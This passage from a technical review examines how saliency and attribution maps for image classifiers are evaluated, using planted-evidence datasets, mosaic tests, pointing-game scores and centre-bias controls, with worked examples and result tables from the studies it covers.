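mass accuracy = (attribution inside the mask) / (attribution in the whole image)

and rank accuracy, which is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside a mask of K pixels. A 10-by-10 square covers only 2.4% of a 64-by-64 image, so a map of random positive numbers would have a mass accuracy of about 0.024. A high score is therefore unlikely to be luck.

### Objects in scenes

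BAM, a dataset by Yang and Kim, consists of objects cut out of COCO photographs and pasted into pictures of scenes. Each picture has two labels, such as "dog" and "bedroom". One network learns to name the object and another learns to name the scene. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, describe its main measure, the model contrast score:

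contrast = (attribution to the dog by the object network) − (attribution to the dog by the scene network).

A good method should give a large positive contrast. Another measure uses only the scene network and compares the same scene with and without the dog. The area the dog covers should get less attribution when the dog is present.

BAM requires only that the dog matter more to one network than to the other. The comparison also exposes methods that just trace outlines. Both networks receive the same picture, so an edge detector produces the same map for each, and the contrast is zero. Yona and Greenfeld's digit-plus-shape task used the same idea. But the contrast doesn't determine how bright the dog should be in either map.

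In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) change the question instead of the network. Each of their 10,000 computer-drawn images shows 3 to 10 solid objects of varying shape, size, colour and material on a grey surface. The network receives an image and a question, and chooses one of 28 answers. A map for "What colour is the small sphere?" should mark the sphere, and a question about a cube in the same image should move the attribution to the cube. There are 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 that may involve several, such as counting questions.

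Arras and colleagues tested ten attribution methods on a Relation Network, a design that compares pairs of image regions. Some of their results contradicted earlier comparisons. They argue that their test is fairer than a deletion test because it uses unaltered images of the kind the network was trained on. The surface is also the same in every image, so it can't reveal the answer.

The masks still involve some guesswork. A shadow on the surface might help the network recognise a shape. To count the red cubes, the network must also determine that the other objects are not red cubes, so a faithful map could mark those objects too.

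### When several objects decide the answer

Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, checked more carefully what their networks had learned. Their images are 64 pixels wide and show up to three white objects in random positions on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The possible combinations give 12 kinds of image. By changing the labels, the researchers trained networks to follow seven different rules. The table shows four of these rules.

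| Rule for the label | What a map should mark when all three objects are present |
|---|---|
| 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 | Large box |
| 0 for the letter A, 1 for B | Letter |
| 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 | Both boxes |
| If the small box is present, the letter decides; otherwise, the large box decides | Small box and letter |

Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of every kind, including images that differed in only one object. Accuracy was almost perfect, which is good evidence that the networks followed the intended rules. A map passed if more than half of its attribution fell on the right objects.

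For the two simple rules, which involve a single object, most methods passed on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Only DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule passed for every kind of image that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. For the five complex rules, average scores fell for every method, though integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT stayed just above one half. Only one version of LRP passed for every kind of image, and it did so under just one rule. The larger networks AlexNet and VGG16 gave similar results.

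The black background may explain much of this pattern. As on MNIST, gradient times input gives black pixels zero attribution if the network receives black as zero, and so do integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a black reference. In an image that contains only the large box, these methods therefore put all the attribution on the box, even if the gradients are random. The four methods that did badly can also give attribution to the black background.

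Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. Scores fell as more objects appeared in the image, although the rule stayed the same. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst-case score was far below one half, even for the simple rules.

Some of the failures under complex rules also depend on how one defines a contribution. Under the last rule in the table, the correct answer for an image with both boxes and the letter B is 1. Removing the large box doesn't change that answer, so Kim and colleagues count any attribution to the large box as a mistake. But the large box's Shapley value is ½, so a method that calculated Shapley values perfectly would lose points. The value is ½ because the large box raises the score from 0 to 1 in the half of all orders of adding the features where it comes before the small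 box, and adds nothing in the rest. This assumes that the network also ignores the large box when the small box is present without a letter, a combination for which the rule gives no label.

The errors under simple rules are still errors, because both definitions agree there. In one example, integrated gradients gave the large box the most attribution, even though the network used only the letter.

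### Shapes and lesions on noisy backgrounds

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, planted shapes on backgrounds that are not black. Their shapes are tetrominoes, made of four blocks like the pieces in Tetris, in grey images of 64 by 64 pixels. In most of the tasks, each image is a weighted sum,

image = α × shape + (1 − α) × background,

where α controls how clearly the shape stands out. The background is independent noise at each pixel, smoothed noise, or an ImageNet photograph. There are four tasks:

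- In the linear task, class 0 has a T near the top left and class 1 has an L near the bottom right.
- The multiplicative task uses the same shapes, but multiplies them with the background instead of adding them.
- In the third task, the T or L can appear anywhere and in any of four orientations.
- In the XOR task, every image contains both shapes. They are both brighter or both darker than the background in class 0, and one is brighter and the other darker in class 1.

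Each of the 12 combinations of task and background has 40,000 images. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a small convolutional network, and applied 16 attribution methods. As controls, they used the outputs of two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. The popular methods often did not significantly outperform the random maps or edge detectors. Maps from different kinds of network could also differ greatly for the same task.

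Medical versions of this test use artificial lesions. *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types* (Budding, Eitel and Ritter, 2021) placed them on computer-generated Perlin noise and on slices of brain MRI scans. The maps varied strongly with the attribution method and the background, so a result on noise may not hold for the same kind of lesion on a scan.

*Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023) describes how to build such images. A program smooths random noise and extracts blobs from it. It labels compact blobs as regular lesions and ragged ones as irregular, then places three to five of one type at random positions in the brain. The same lesions on a black background form the mask. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a benchmark of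 this kind based on scans of 1,007 healthy adults aged 22 to 37.

Every image contains lesions, so only their shape predicts the label. A network might therefore use just their outlines, while the mask covers their full area. Mass accuracy doesn't penalise a map for marking only the outlines, but a measure of overlap would.

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles, each either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes have the same distribution of backgrounds, and the test scenes don't appear in training. Four networks (two older convolutional networks, a newer one and a transformer) reached about 99% accuracy.

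Domeniconi and colleagues used this dataset to compare tests of attribution maps, not the attribution methods themselves. They made maps with ten methods and measured how similar each map was to its mask. They then checked which tests that don't use the mask gave scores that correlated best with this similarity. A new test called ARCC did best. It combines the ROAD removal test with two other measures, one that rewards small highlighted areas and one that checks whether a map stays similar after the parts of the image it doesn't highlight are hidden. The widely used Average Drop did worst. It measures how far the class probability falls when only the highlighted parts remain, so a map that highlights everything gets a perfect score.

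The result for Average Drop is convincing, since it also came last on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-drawn birds. ARCC's lead is less certain. Many of the planted shapes are small, which favours ARCC because it rewards small marked areas, and on FunnyBirds ARCC did about as well as ROAD alone.

### Should a map mark an input that is uninformative on its own?

Domeniconi and colleagues argue that a map must be wrong if it marks the background, because the background in their images can't predict the class. But a network may need an input that predicts nothing on its own, which statisticians call a suppressor variable.

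Suppose the label is a signal s, equally often 1 and −1, and a model receives two inputs:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n,

where n is random noise. The second input contains only noise, so it is useless for guessing the label. But the best model is

f = x₁ − x₂ = s,

which is always correct. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, a model that uses only x₁ is right 63% of the time.

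For s = 1 and n = 3, the inputs are 4 and 3. Gradient times input, or integrated gradients with a reference of zero, gives them attributions of 4 and −3. If n is −3 instead, the inputs are −2 and −3 and the attributions are −2 and 3. Both attributions change sign, although the label and the score are 1 in both cases.

The same thing happens in images. In Clark and colleagues' smoothed noise, a background pixel next to the shape has almost the same noise as the shape's own pixels, so subtracting the background pixel makes the shape clearer. In a photograph, a network might use the background to estimate the lighting and correct an object's brightness.

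Clark and colleagues think a map should not mark suppressors. They require an important feature to be statistically associated with the label, or linked to it by the way the data were made. This matters in practice because a doctor who sees healthy tissue highlighted on a scan may conclude that it shows signs of disease. One alternative is to measure how each input varies with the model's output across the dataset, which gives 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Clark and colleagues cite earlier work in which maps based on this idea gave the best explanations of linear models.

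The opposite view follows from the usual definition of faithfulness, because x₂ influences the output. Changing x₂ from 3 to 0 raises the score from 1 to 4, so the sensitivity axiom requires x₂ to get a non-zero attribution when the reference inputs are 4 and 0. An engineer would also want to know about x₂, because the model will fail if a new camera or scanner changes the background noise.

The second view is more convincing for a map that is meant to explain the network. The alternative measure describes the data as much as the model. If there were a third input identical to x₁ that the model ignored, it would also get a score of 1. The XOR task is also a problem for the first view. Each shape is brighter half the time in both classes, so neither predicts the label alone, yet Clark and colleagues count both as important because they planted them. The model needs the second shape to interpret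 the first, just as it needs x₂ to interpret x₁.

Some of the attribution that Clark and colleagues count as false may therefore be faithful. With independent noise, the background pixels contain no information about the noise on the shape, so attribution to them is harder to defend as faithful. In either case, the doctor has good reason not to read a highlighted area as evidence of disease.

### Does the network use only the planted part?

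High accuracy shows that the network gets the information it needs, but not that it uses every pixel in the mask and no others. In the linear tetromino task, a network could look only for the T and choose class 1 whenever the T is missing. Clark and colleagues therefore include both positions in the mask and accept that a network may use only some of the masked pixels. Mass accuracy allows for this, but their measure of how far the attribution lies from the mask does so only partly.

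The network may also use pixels outside the mask. To distinguish an empty circle from a filled one in the *Waldo* images, it has to use the pixels inside the ring. If the mask contains only the ring, a faithful map gets a lower score for marking the inside. Edge filters also compare the pixels on both sides of a boundary, so we should expect some attribution just outside a shape.

Kim and colleagues change one object at a time, which rules out many of these alternatives at the level of whole objects. FunnyBirds goes further by measuring each part's importance. For example, its program redraws the bird without its beak and records how much the network's output changes. Redrawing avoids the hole that a deletion test would have to fill, but the experimenter still chooses to define importance as the effect of removing one part. A review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describes another design,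 which replaces the trained network with a hand-built classifier that searches for a known pattern. The correct answer is then certain, but the classifier may not resemble a trained network.

### Mosaics of photographs

Mosaics let experimenters use real photographs without planting anything inside them. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, put four photographs in a two-by-two grid. Two belong to the target class and two to other classes. Their score is

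Focus = (positive attribution on the two target photographs) / (positive attribution on the whole mosaic).

A uniform map scores 0.5. Arias-Duart and colleagues tested three networks on four datasets: cats and dogs, museum artworks, indoor scenes and ImageNet.

| Method | Lowest and highest average Focus | ResNet-18 on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.79–0.97 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.60–0.97 | 0.88 |
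| LIME (cats and dogs, artworks only) | 0.67–0.97 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.60–0.76 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.50–0.69 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50–0.58 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM had the highest average score in 8 of the 12 experiments. Randomising the network's top layer as a control lowered Grad-CAM's score to about 0.5.

LRP's high scores are surprising because this version uses only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, and Sixt and colleagues had found that such rules lose information about the class. A likely explanation is that this version keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers. These could concentrate the attribution on the right photographs before the positive rule is applied, and convolution would then keep it in roughly the same place.

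The low scores for integrated gradients may also be misleading, because Focus discards negative values. Suppose the target photographs contain neighbouring attributions of 5 and −3, and the other photographs contain 4 and −4. Counting only the positive values gives a Focus of 5/9, or 0.56. Averaging each pair first gives 1 and 0, which raises Focus to 1.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele found this effect in real maps in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022). They used mosaics of four classes, in which a uniform map scores 0.25. Unblurred integrated gradients maps did poorly, but heavily blurred ones did better than Grad-CAM on VGG11. Even without blurring, integrated gradients came close to Grad-CAM when both explained only the final part of the network. Some of Grad-CAM's lead therefore comes from explaining less of the network.

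Mosaics don't guarantee that the evidence lies in the target photographs. Arias-Duart and colleagues show a mosaic of peacocks and iguanas in which the Grad-CAM map for "peacock" partly marked the round patch on an iguana's jaw, which looks like the eyespot on a peacock's feather. The Focus was only 0.49. If the network did respond to the patch, the map was faithful and the score was unfair. They use such cases to look for biases in networks. However, a low score can result from a fault in either the method or the network, and the mosaic alone isn't enough to tell which.

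### Regions that cannot affect the answer

Rao and colleagues removed this ambiguity by changing the network. In their DiFull test, each photograph in the mosaic goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. The bottom-right photograph shows the same class as the top-left one, so a method that marks a class wherever it appears will wrongly mark both.

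Grad-CAM marked both photographs because it averages the gradient over each feature map. Two dogs that activate the same feature maps therefore get similar attributions, even if only one affects the score. LayerCAM, a related method that keeps the gradient at each position, did not have this problem. RISE gave noisy maps because its random masks often cover relevant and irrelevant areas together. Occlusion did well, and the backpropagation methods were almost perfect.

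The backpropagation methods pass almost automatically, since the gradient is exactly zero for a photograph not connected to the score. Guided backpropagation passes too, although its maps barely change with the class. DiFull is therefore better for exposing one kind of error than for ranking methods. Rao and colleagues also note that it can't be used to determine which pixels within the connected photograph should receive attribution.

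At the IJCAI conference in 2025, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, presented a theorem about the same error. It concerns a network with one convolutional layer, a rectifier, max-pooling and a linear output. They set the output weights for the lower half of the feature maps to zero, so the lower half of the image can't affect the score, apart from a narrow strip near the border. All the other weights are random. If G is the Grad-CAM value at some position, its average over these random networks satisfies

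E[G] ≥ [(V − 20) / √V] × √(h′w′ / 16π) × [τ² / (hw)] × ‖m‖.

V is the number of filters and must be greater than 20. The feature maps are h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after it. τ² is the variance of the random weights, and ‖m‖ is the norm of the image patch at that position. The right side is positive wherever the patch is not black, including in the disconnected half.

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight based on the connected half, and with random network weights, that weight is as likely to be positive as negative. Grad-CAM then sets negative weighted sums to zero, so the average is above zero, even in the disconnected half. In the researchers' MNIST example, Grad-CAM marks part of the digit's lower half, which the network can't use.

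Since the theorem covers only untrained networks, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also trained a version of VGG16 on ImageNet in which the bottom 54 of 224 pixel rows could not affect the answer. It classified 66.5% of the validation images correctly, compared with 71.5% without the restriction. They then made pictures with one object in the connected area and another of the same class in the disconnected strip, and measured

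μ = 100 × (norm of the map in the strip) / (norm of the whole map).

On pictures assembled from ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM had an average μ of 22.7. Six related methods ranged from 19.9 to 51.7, and HiResCAM scored exactly 0. The norm used to compute μ squares the values first, so μ is not the percentage of attribution in the strip. A uniform map would score about 49, so Grad-CAM wrongly marks the strip, but much less strongly than a uniform map would.

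The error also depends on the network's design. VGG16 has fully connected layers that can treat each position differently. An ordinary ResNet ends in the averaging step that CAM requires, so the gradient in its last convolutional layer is the same at every position. Averaging that gradient loses nothing, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map. In earlier layers the gradient does vary, so the two maps can still differ.

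### What drawn images leave out

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reviewed 16 experimental designs that plant evidence in images and found that the best method varied from study to study, although some methods never came first. Some of this variation is predictable, because black backgrounds help methods that multiply by the pixel value, mosaics suit coarse maps, and disconnected regions suit methods based on the exact gradient.

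Drawn images also omit much of what makes photographs difficult. A tetromino looks nearly the same every time, whereas dogs vary in breed and posture and may be partly hidden. A network can recognise a dog by combining many weak clues, so there may be no single area that a map should mark. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes and plan to add more kinds of objects and partly covered ones.

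Most of these datasets also deliberately remove the link between an object and its surroundings. In the *Waldo* images, for example, every class has the same backgrounds. In ordinary photographs, boats usually appear with water, and one of the main reasons to make a map is to find out whether a network relies on the water. Some researchers therefore plant a trigger in an ImageNet classifier. This keeps the natural surroundings, but the cue being tested is artificial.

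Kim and colleagues regard scores on their drawn images as a rough upper limit on what a method can achieve in realistic conditions. The drop in scores with stadium backgrounds supports this for their task. The limit is less certain as a general rule, because the networks differ as well as the images. For example, the convolutional network in *XAI-TRIS* has only four convolutional layers and chooses between two classes. A method that does badly on it might do better on a network trained on millions of photographs.

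## How do centred objects affect the findings?

Photographers tend to put their subject near the middle of the image, whereas the shapes in a drawn dataset can be placed anywhere. Dabkowski and Gal note that a large share of ImageNet images have a large, dominant object in the centre. In ordinary photographs, an attribution map that is bright in the middle will therefore often cover the object, regardless of which parts of the image the network used. Many convolutional networks are also more sensitive to central pixels than to those near the edge, even before training. Both effects can make a map look more informative than it is.

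### Drawing a box from a map

Many datasets include a labelled box around each object. In bounding-box localisation, a program turns the attribution map into a box and measures how much the two boxes overlap. Dabkowski and Gal kept the pixels with a map value above 0.5 and drew the smallest box containing them. They counted a success if the overlap (the area in both boxes divided by the area in at least one) was above 0.5 for any of the labelled boxes. The program was given the correct class, so the test measures only how well the map locates the object.

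For comparison, Dabkowski and Gal used a fixed rectangle in the middle of the image, covering half its area. It failed on 46.3% of the ImageNet validation images. Boxes from class activation mapping failed on 48.1% and those from layer-wise relevance propagation on 57.8%, so two published methods did worse than a rectangle that depends on neither the photograph nor the network. Boxes from the gradient failed on 41.7%. Dabkowski and Gal's mask network did best, failing on 36.9%, but that is only about a fifth fewer errors than the rectangle made.

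The rectangle does well because the rule is easy to satisfy when objects are large and central. Suppose the labelled box has the same centre and proportions as the rectangle, which covers half the image, and that the box covers a fraction a of the image. The overlap is a/0.5 if a is below one half, and 0.5/a if it is above. It is therefore greater than 0.5 whenever the box covers more than a quarter of the image but not all of it. Many ImageNet objects are large enough. A box around the entire image failed on 59.7% of the images, so in the other 40.3% a labelled box filled more than half the picture.

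The results also depend on how the program turns a map into a box. In *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, Elliott, Law and Russell (2019) tried three kinds of threshold on the first 2,000 validation images. The error for integrated gradients was 44% with one kind and 51% with another. Even with the best threshold for each, seven of the ten earlier methods they tested had errors of 47% or more. They did not test a central rectangle, which needs no network, but it would probably fail on about 46% of these images too. If so, most of the ten methods did no better.

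A map that is bright in the middle may still be right about the network. Dabkowski and Gal also cropped each photograph to a box, enlarged the crop and gave it to the classifier. They computed

s = log(a) − log(p),

where a is the box's share of the image, counted as at least 0.05, and p is the probability of the correct class. A low value is good. The whole image scored 1.366 and the central rectangle 0.645. Since log(0.5) is −0.693, halving the area accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the classifier was on average slightly more confident with the central half than with the whole photograph. The middle of an ImageNet photograph usually does contain the evidence. The difficulty is that a localisation score gives a map credit for marking this area even if the method obtained no information from the network.

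### Pointing at the object

A box test penalises a map that marks only a dog's face, although the face may be all that the network needed. The pointing game avoids this by using a single point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, introduced it to test whether a map can distinguish between classes in the same picture. A program finds the highest point of the map for a class and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of that class:

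score = hits / (hits + misses).

Researchers usually compute this score for each class and then average over the classes. They often report a second score for a difficult subset of images, in which the object covers less than a quarter of the image and an object of another class is also present.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Excitation Backprop, starts with a probability of 1 at the chosen class and passes it down through the network. Each unit divides its probability among the units below it in proportion to their contributions, as in layer-wise relevance propagation, but only positive weights count. As a result, in a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for "elephant" also marked the zebra. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues made a second map for "not elephant" by reversing the signs of the last layer's weights, and subtracted it from the first. This cancelled much of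 what the two maps had in common and left the elephant more clearly marked.

Elliott and colleagues ran the pointing game on PASCAL VOC with a version of VGG16 that can assign several classes to one image. As a control, they always pointed at the centre of the image. The centre hit the right object 69.6% of the time on all images, but only 42.4% of the time on the difficult subset. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their results and show how much of the possible improvement over the centre each method achieved:

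share of possible gain = (method's score − centre's score) / (100 − centre's score).

| Method | Score, all images | Score, difficult subset | Share of possible gain, all images | Share of possible gain, difficult subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.6% | 42.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Deconvolution | 67.5% | 44.2% | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| Guided backpropagation | 75.9% | 53.0% | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Gradient | 76.3% | 56.9% | 0.22 | 0.25 |
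| Excitation Backprop | 77.1% | 56.6% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 74.0% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| RISE | 86.7% | 75.4% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0% | 77.3% | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Excitation Backprop closed about a quarter of the gap between the centre point's score and a perfect score. The fraction is (77.1 − 69.6)/(100 − 69.6) ≈ 0.25 for the full set of images and (56.6 − 42.4)/(100 − 42.4) ≈ 0.25 for the difficult subset. Deconvolution scored lower than the centre point on the full set.

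The shares hardly change between the two sets, although the raw scores fall by 27 points for the centre and by 10 to 23 for every other method in the table. So the methods don't seem to lose their advantage over the centre when objects are small and appear alongside other objects. Their scores fall largely because pointing at the middle works less well. This adjustment is rough, because a method may miss objects that the centre hits, and a faithful map may be unable to reach 100% if the network relies on something beside the object.

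Image size also affects the score. When Elliott and colleagues enlarged the photographs by a factor of 1.5, without changing the network's weights or the attribution method, the gradient's score on all images rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, and its share of the possible gain rose from 0.22 to 0.49. The network scores many overlapping regions of each photograph, and a larger photograph contains more of them. Pointing-game results from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies prepared the images in the same way.

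### Why central pixels can have more influence

A filter centred on an edge pixel extends beyond the image. Most convolutional networks therefore add a border of zeros, called zero padding. This keeps the feature maps from shrinking at every layer, but edge pixels still have less influence than central ones.

Take a row of five pixels and a filter three pixels wide, with one zero added at each end. The filter has five positions. Each of the three inner pixels contributes to three of them, but each end pixel contributes to only two. From left to right, the counts are

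2, 3, 3, 3, 2.

If a second layer of the same kind follows, each pixel can influence the result by several routes. The middle pixel reaches three positions in the first layer, and each of these reaches three in the second, which makes nine routes. The left pixel reaches one position with two onward routes and one with three, which makes five. The counts are now

5, 8, 9, 8, 5.

If all the weights are 1, every rectifier is active, and the score is the sum of the outputs, then these route counts are exactly the gradients, and the map is brightest in the middle for any image. In two dimensions, the horizontal and vertical counts multiply, so a corner pixel has 25 routes and the central pixel has 81. With random weights, many contributions cancel. In a layer with many filters, the typical gradient size then grows roughly with the square root of the number of routes, so it would still be 1.8 times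 as large in the centre as in the corners.

*Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* gives this kind of explanation and compares the effect to the fovea, the small area of the retina with the sharpest vision. A single 3-by-3 filter uses an inner pixel nine times, but it uses a corner pixel only once without padding and four times with zero padding. Zero padding therefore weakens the bias considerably but does not remove it, and the paper reaches the same conclusion for deeper networks. Without padding, the imbalance grows exponentially with the number of layers.

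This effect covers a larger share of a small image. After n layers of width 3, only pixels within n places of the edge have fewer routes than the rest. Ten such layers leave 8% of a 28-by-28 MNIST image unaffected, compared with 83% of a 224-by-224 photograph. However, networks for photographs also use pooling, which makes one position in a coarse feature map cover many pixels, so a few layers near the output can extend the effect far into the picture.

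Padding also changes the network's computation from pixels to score. *Mind the Pad* (2020) isolates this effect by giving a network an image of zeros. The first layer's output is uniform because every position returns the layer's constant. In the second layer, positions near the border combine these constants with padding zeros, so their outputs differ from those further in. If the constant is 1 and the later filters contain only ones, with no further constants, the next two layers again output 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 and then 5, 8, 9, 8, 5. In the real networks, the feature maps had visible lines that matched nothing in the scene.

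A network can learn to use these border patterns to work out where it is in the image. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) found that VGG networks trained without zero padding were much worse than those trained with it at finding the most noticeable object in a picture and at labelling each pixel. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) describes a more direct experiment, in which networks had to output a square in the middle of the image. Networks came closer to producing the square as their receptive fields (the area of the input that each output unit can depend on) got larger, until the error reached zero. Training on randomly cropped images prevented the networks from learning this. A classifier trained on centred photographs could similarly learn to favour the middle instead of finding the object.

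### Maps from untrained networks

*When Random Saliency Looks Trained* (ICML 2026) connects this bias with attribution maps. It reports that maps from convolutional networks concentrate on the centre even when both the weights and the input are random. Its experiments change one part of the network's design at a time and trace the bias to features such as zero padding and the growth of the receptive field from layer to layer. Both affect the number of routes from a pixel to the score, so the counting argument is one possible explanation for the result.

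The bias was largely absent from vision transformers and multilayer perceptrons (networks made only of fully connected layers), as one would expect from the counting argument. In a multilayer perceptron, every pixel connects to every unit in the first layer, so all pixels have the same number of routes. A vision transformer's patches usually don't overlap, and each can exchange information with all the others.

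But such networks can still learn from their training data to prefer the object, and therefore the centre. *ConwayNet* (2026) measures this on 1,000 MNIST test images by comparing the average size of the gradient on and off the digit. In a plain multilayer perceptron, the gradient was about twice as large on the digit as off it. Adding a layer in which neighbouring units inhibit each other raised this ratio to about five. These figures come from one network of each kind, and a brighter digit in the map doesn't show that the second network relied on the digit more. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, that CLIP-family models, including recent ones, focus disproportionately on the middle of an image. Many CLIP models use transformers to process images, so convolution is unlikely to be the only source of centre bias.

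The randomisation test is harder to interpret if the trained network and the random one are both most sensitive to central pixels, because their maps will then look alike for a reason unrelated to the attribution method. This strengthens Yona and Greenfeld's objection that the two maps may correctly match when an image contains only one object. The gradient is still accurate for the random network, because changing the central pixels would affect its score more than changing others would. But a person who sees the object highlighted could easily conclude that the network had recognised it.

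*A Random CNN Sees Objects* reports that a convolutional network can locate objects surprisingly well before training, and attributes this to a natural tendency to focus on objects. Centring may explain part of the result, since the object in a typical photograph is near the middle, and a network that favours the middle will often mark it. Either way, good localisation alone can't show that training has taught a network to recognise the object.

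### Better localisation without better faithfulness

Even a map that marks the object more accurately than a central blob may not be faithful. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to produce particular kinds of map. They trained a ResNet-50 to distinguish three types of tumour in 3,064 brain MRI slices from 233 patients. Radiologists had outlined each tumour, but training did not use the outlines.

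Akter and colleagues compared ordinary training with a method called Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency, which adds a second objective:

1. The program makes a Grad-CAM map of a scan.
2. It transforms the scan, for example by flipping it, and makes a map of the new version.
3. It applies the same transformation to the first map.
4. Training rewards the network if the two maps resemble each other more than the second resembles maps of other scans.

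The total training loss was the classification loss plus 0.25 times the loss for this objective. The table shows averages over five tests, each on patients whose scans were not in the training data.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with the map objective |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.63% | 94.87% |
| Pointing game | 27.24% | 36.02% |
| Mass accuracy (share of attribution on the tumour) | 11.17% | 18.01% |
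| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF, a test that removes whole regions in order of attribution (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both localisation scores improved clearly, but the three faithfulness tests gave conflicting results. The change in the deletion score was smaller than its standard deviation across the five tests, so it doesn't show that the maps became less faithful. Akter and colleagues conclude only that localisation improved without a consistent gain in faithfulness.

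A faithful map might miss the tumour because, as earlier research found, the type of tumour in these images can be predicted from information outside it, including the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. For pituitary tumours, both networks were right more than 94% of the time, but the highest point of the map lay on the tumour in only 7% of cases with ordinary training and 13% with the additional objective. The networks may have relied on other parts of the scan. The maps are also coarse. Grad-CAM used a layer with a 12 by 12 grid for images 384 pixels wide, so its highest point can miss a small tumour even if it falls in the right area.

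The faithfulness scores are hard to interpret because the maps come from two different networks. The additional objective changes the weights, so the second network might really rely more on the tumour. It might also react differently to removed pixels for reasons unrelated to its maps, which would affect the deletion and insertion scores. Akter and colleagues note that they used only one dataset, one network design, one attribution method and one random seed. They also did not measure how consistent the maps were under transformation, although the additional training was meant to make them consistent. Their recommendation to report localisation and faithfulness separately doesn't depend on these questions, because the scores measure different things.

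### Moving the object, adding others and using a centre control

Moving the object away from the centre can show whether an attribution map favours the object or the centre of the image. *When Random Saliency Looks Trained* uses a corner-shift benchmark and the Center-Shift Index, which measures how the attribution is redistributed when the object moves. In trained networks, the attribution shifted partly towards the object's new position, whereas the maps of random networks still depended mainly on the network's design.

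A simpler measure is the fraction of an object's movement that the map's centre of mass follows. If the object moves 80 pixels to the left and the centre of mass moves 60 pixels with it, the fraction is three quarters. A fixed central blob would score zero. An edge detector would score nearly one if the background were plain, so the test also needs a comparison with a randomised network or between classes.

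Moving the object can also change how the network works. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) reports that accuracy drops for objects near the border. It also compares attribution maps before and after such a shift for U-nets, which are convolutional networks that produce an output for each pixel. The maps changed greatly when the object was near an edge if the U-net had been trained only on centred objects, but not if its training had included objects near the edges. A map that changes when the object moves may therefore be faithful to a network that has learned to treat the border differently. Recording the class score before and after the move helps to detect this. The experimenter should also avoid leaving a gap in the object's old position, because filling it raises the same problems as in a deletion test.

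Adding more objects also removes the advantage of the centre. In a two-by-two mosaic, a blob in the middle covers all four photographs equally and scores no better than a uniform map. In an ordinary photograph with a cat and a dog, the central blob is the same for both classes, so it can't be right about both unless the animals overlap. The difficult subset of the pointing game includes such pictures, but always pointing at the centre still scores 42.4% there, because a small object can be in the middle.

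The cheapest precaution is a centre control map, which can be a blob such as

c = exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance from the middle of the image and σ sets the width of the blob. The experimenter scores it with the same rules as the real maps. The width matters in a box test, so a fair comparison adjusts it as carefully as the thresholds for the attribution methods. Correcting for the size of the object isn't enough. *ConwayNet* divides the share of attribution on the object by the object's share of the image, which gives 1 for a uniform map. If an object covers 20% of the image and receives 50% of the attribution, the result is 2.5, but a central blob could score just as well if the object is in the middle.

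Research on eye movements has the same problem. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* tests how closely a model's sequence of gaze points matches a person's on CIFAR-10 images. A baseline that always looks at the centre scored surprisingly well on common measures, so the paper proposes a score that corrects for this advantage.

A single blob may not match the area that a given method or network tends to highlight, which might be the lower middle of the image. A stricter control keeps the real maps but scores each one against the object in a different photograph. If a method's maps hit 75% of the objects in their own photographs and 70% in different ones, most of its score comes from where objects usually are, and only 5 points depend on the particular photograph.

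## Do findings on simple datasets hold on harder images?

Many of the experiments described so far used handwritten digits, tiny photographs or drawn shapes, and their results may not all apply to ordinary photographs or medical scans. Rankings of attribution methods often change from one dataset to another. A fault with a known cause is more predictable, because it can appear wherever the cause is present.

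### The same tests on eight datasets

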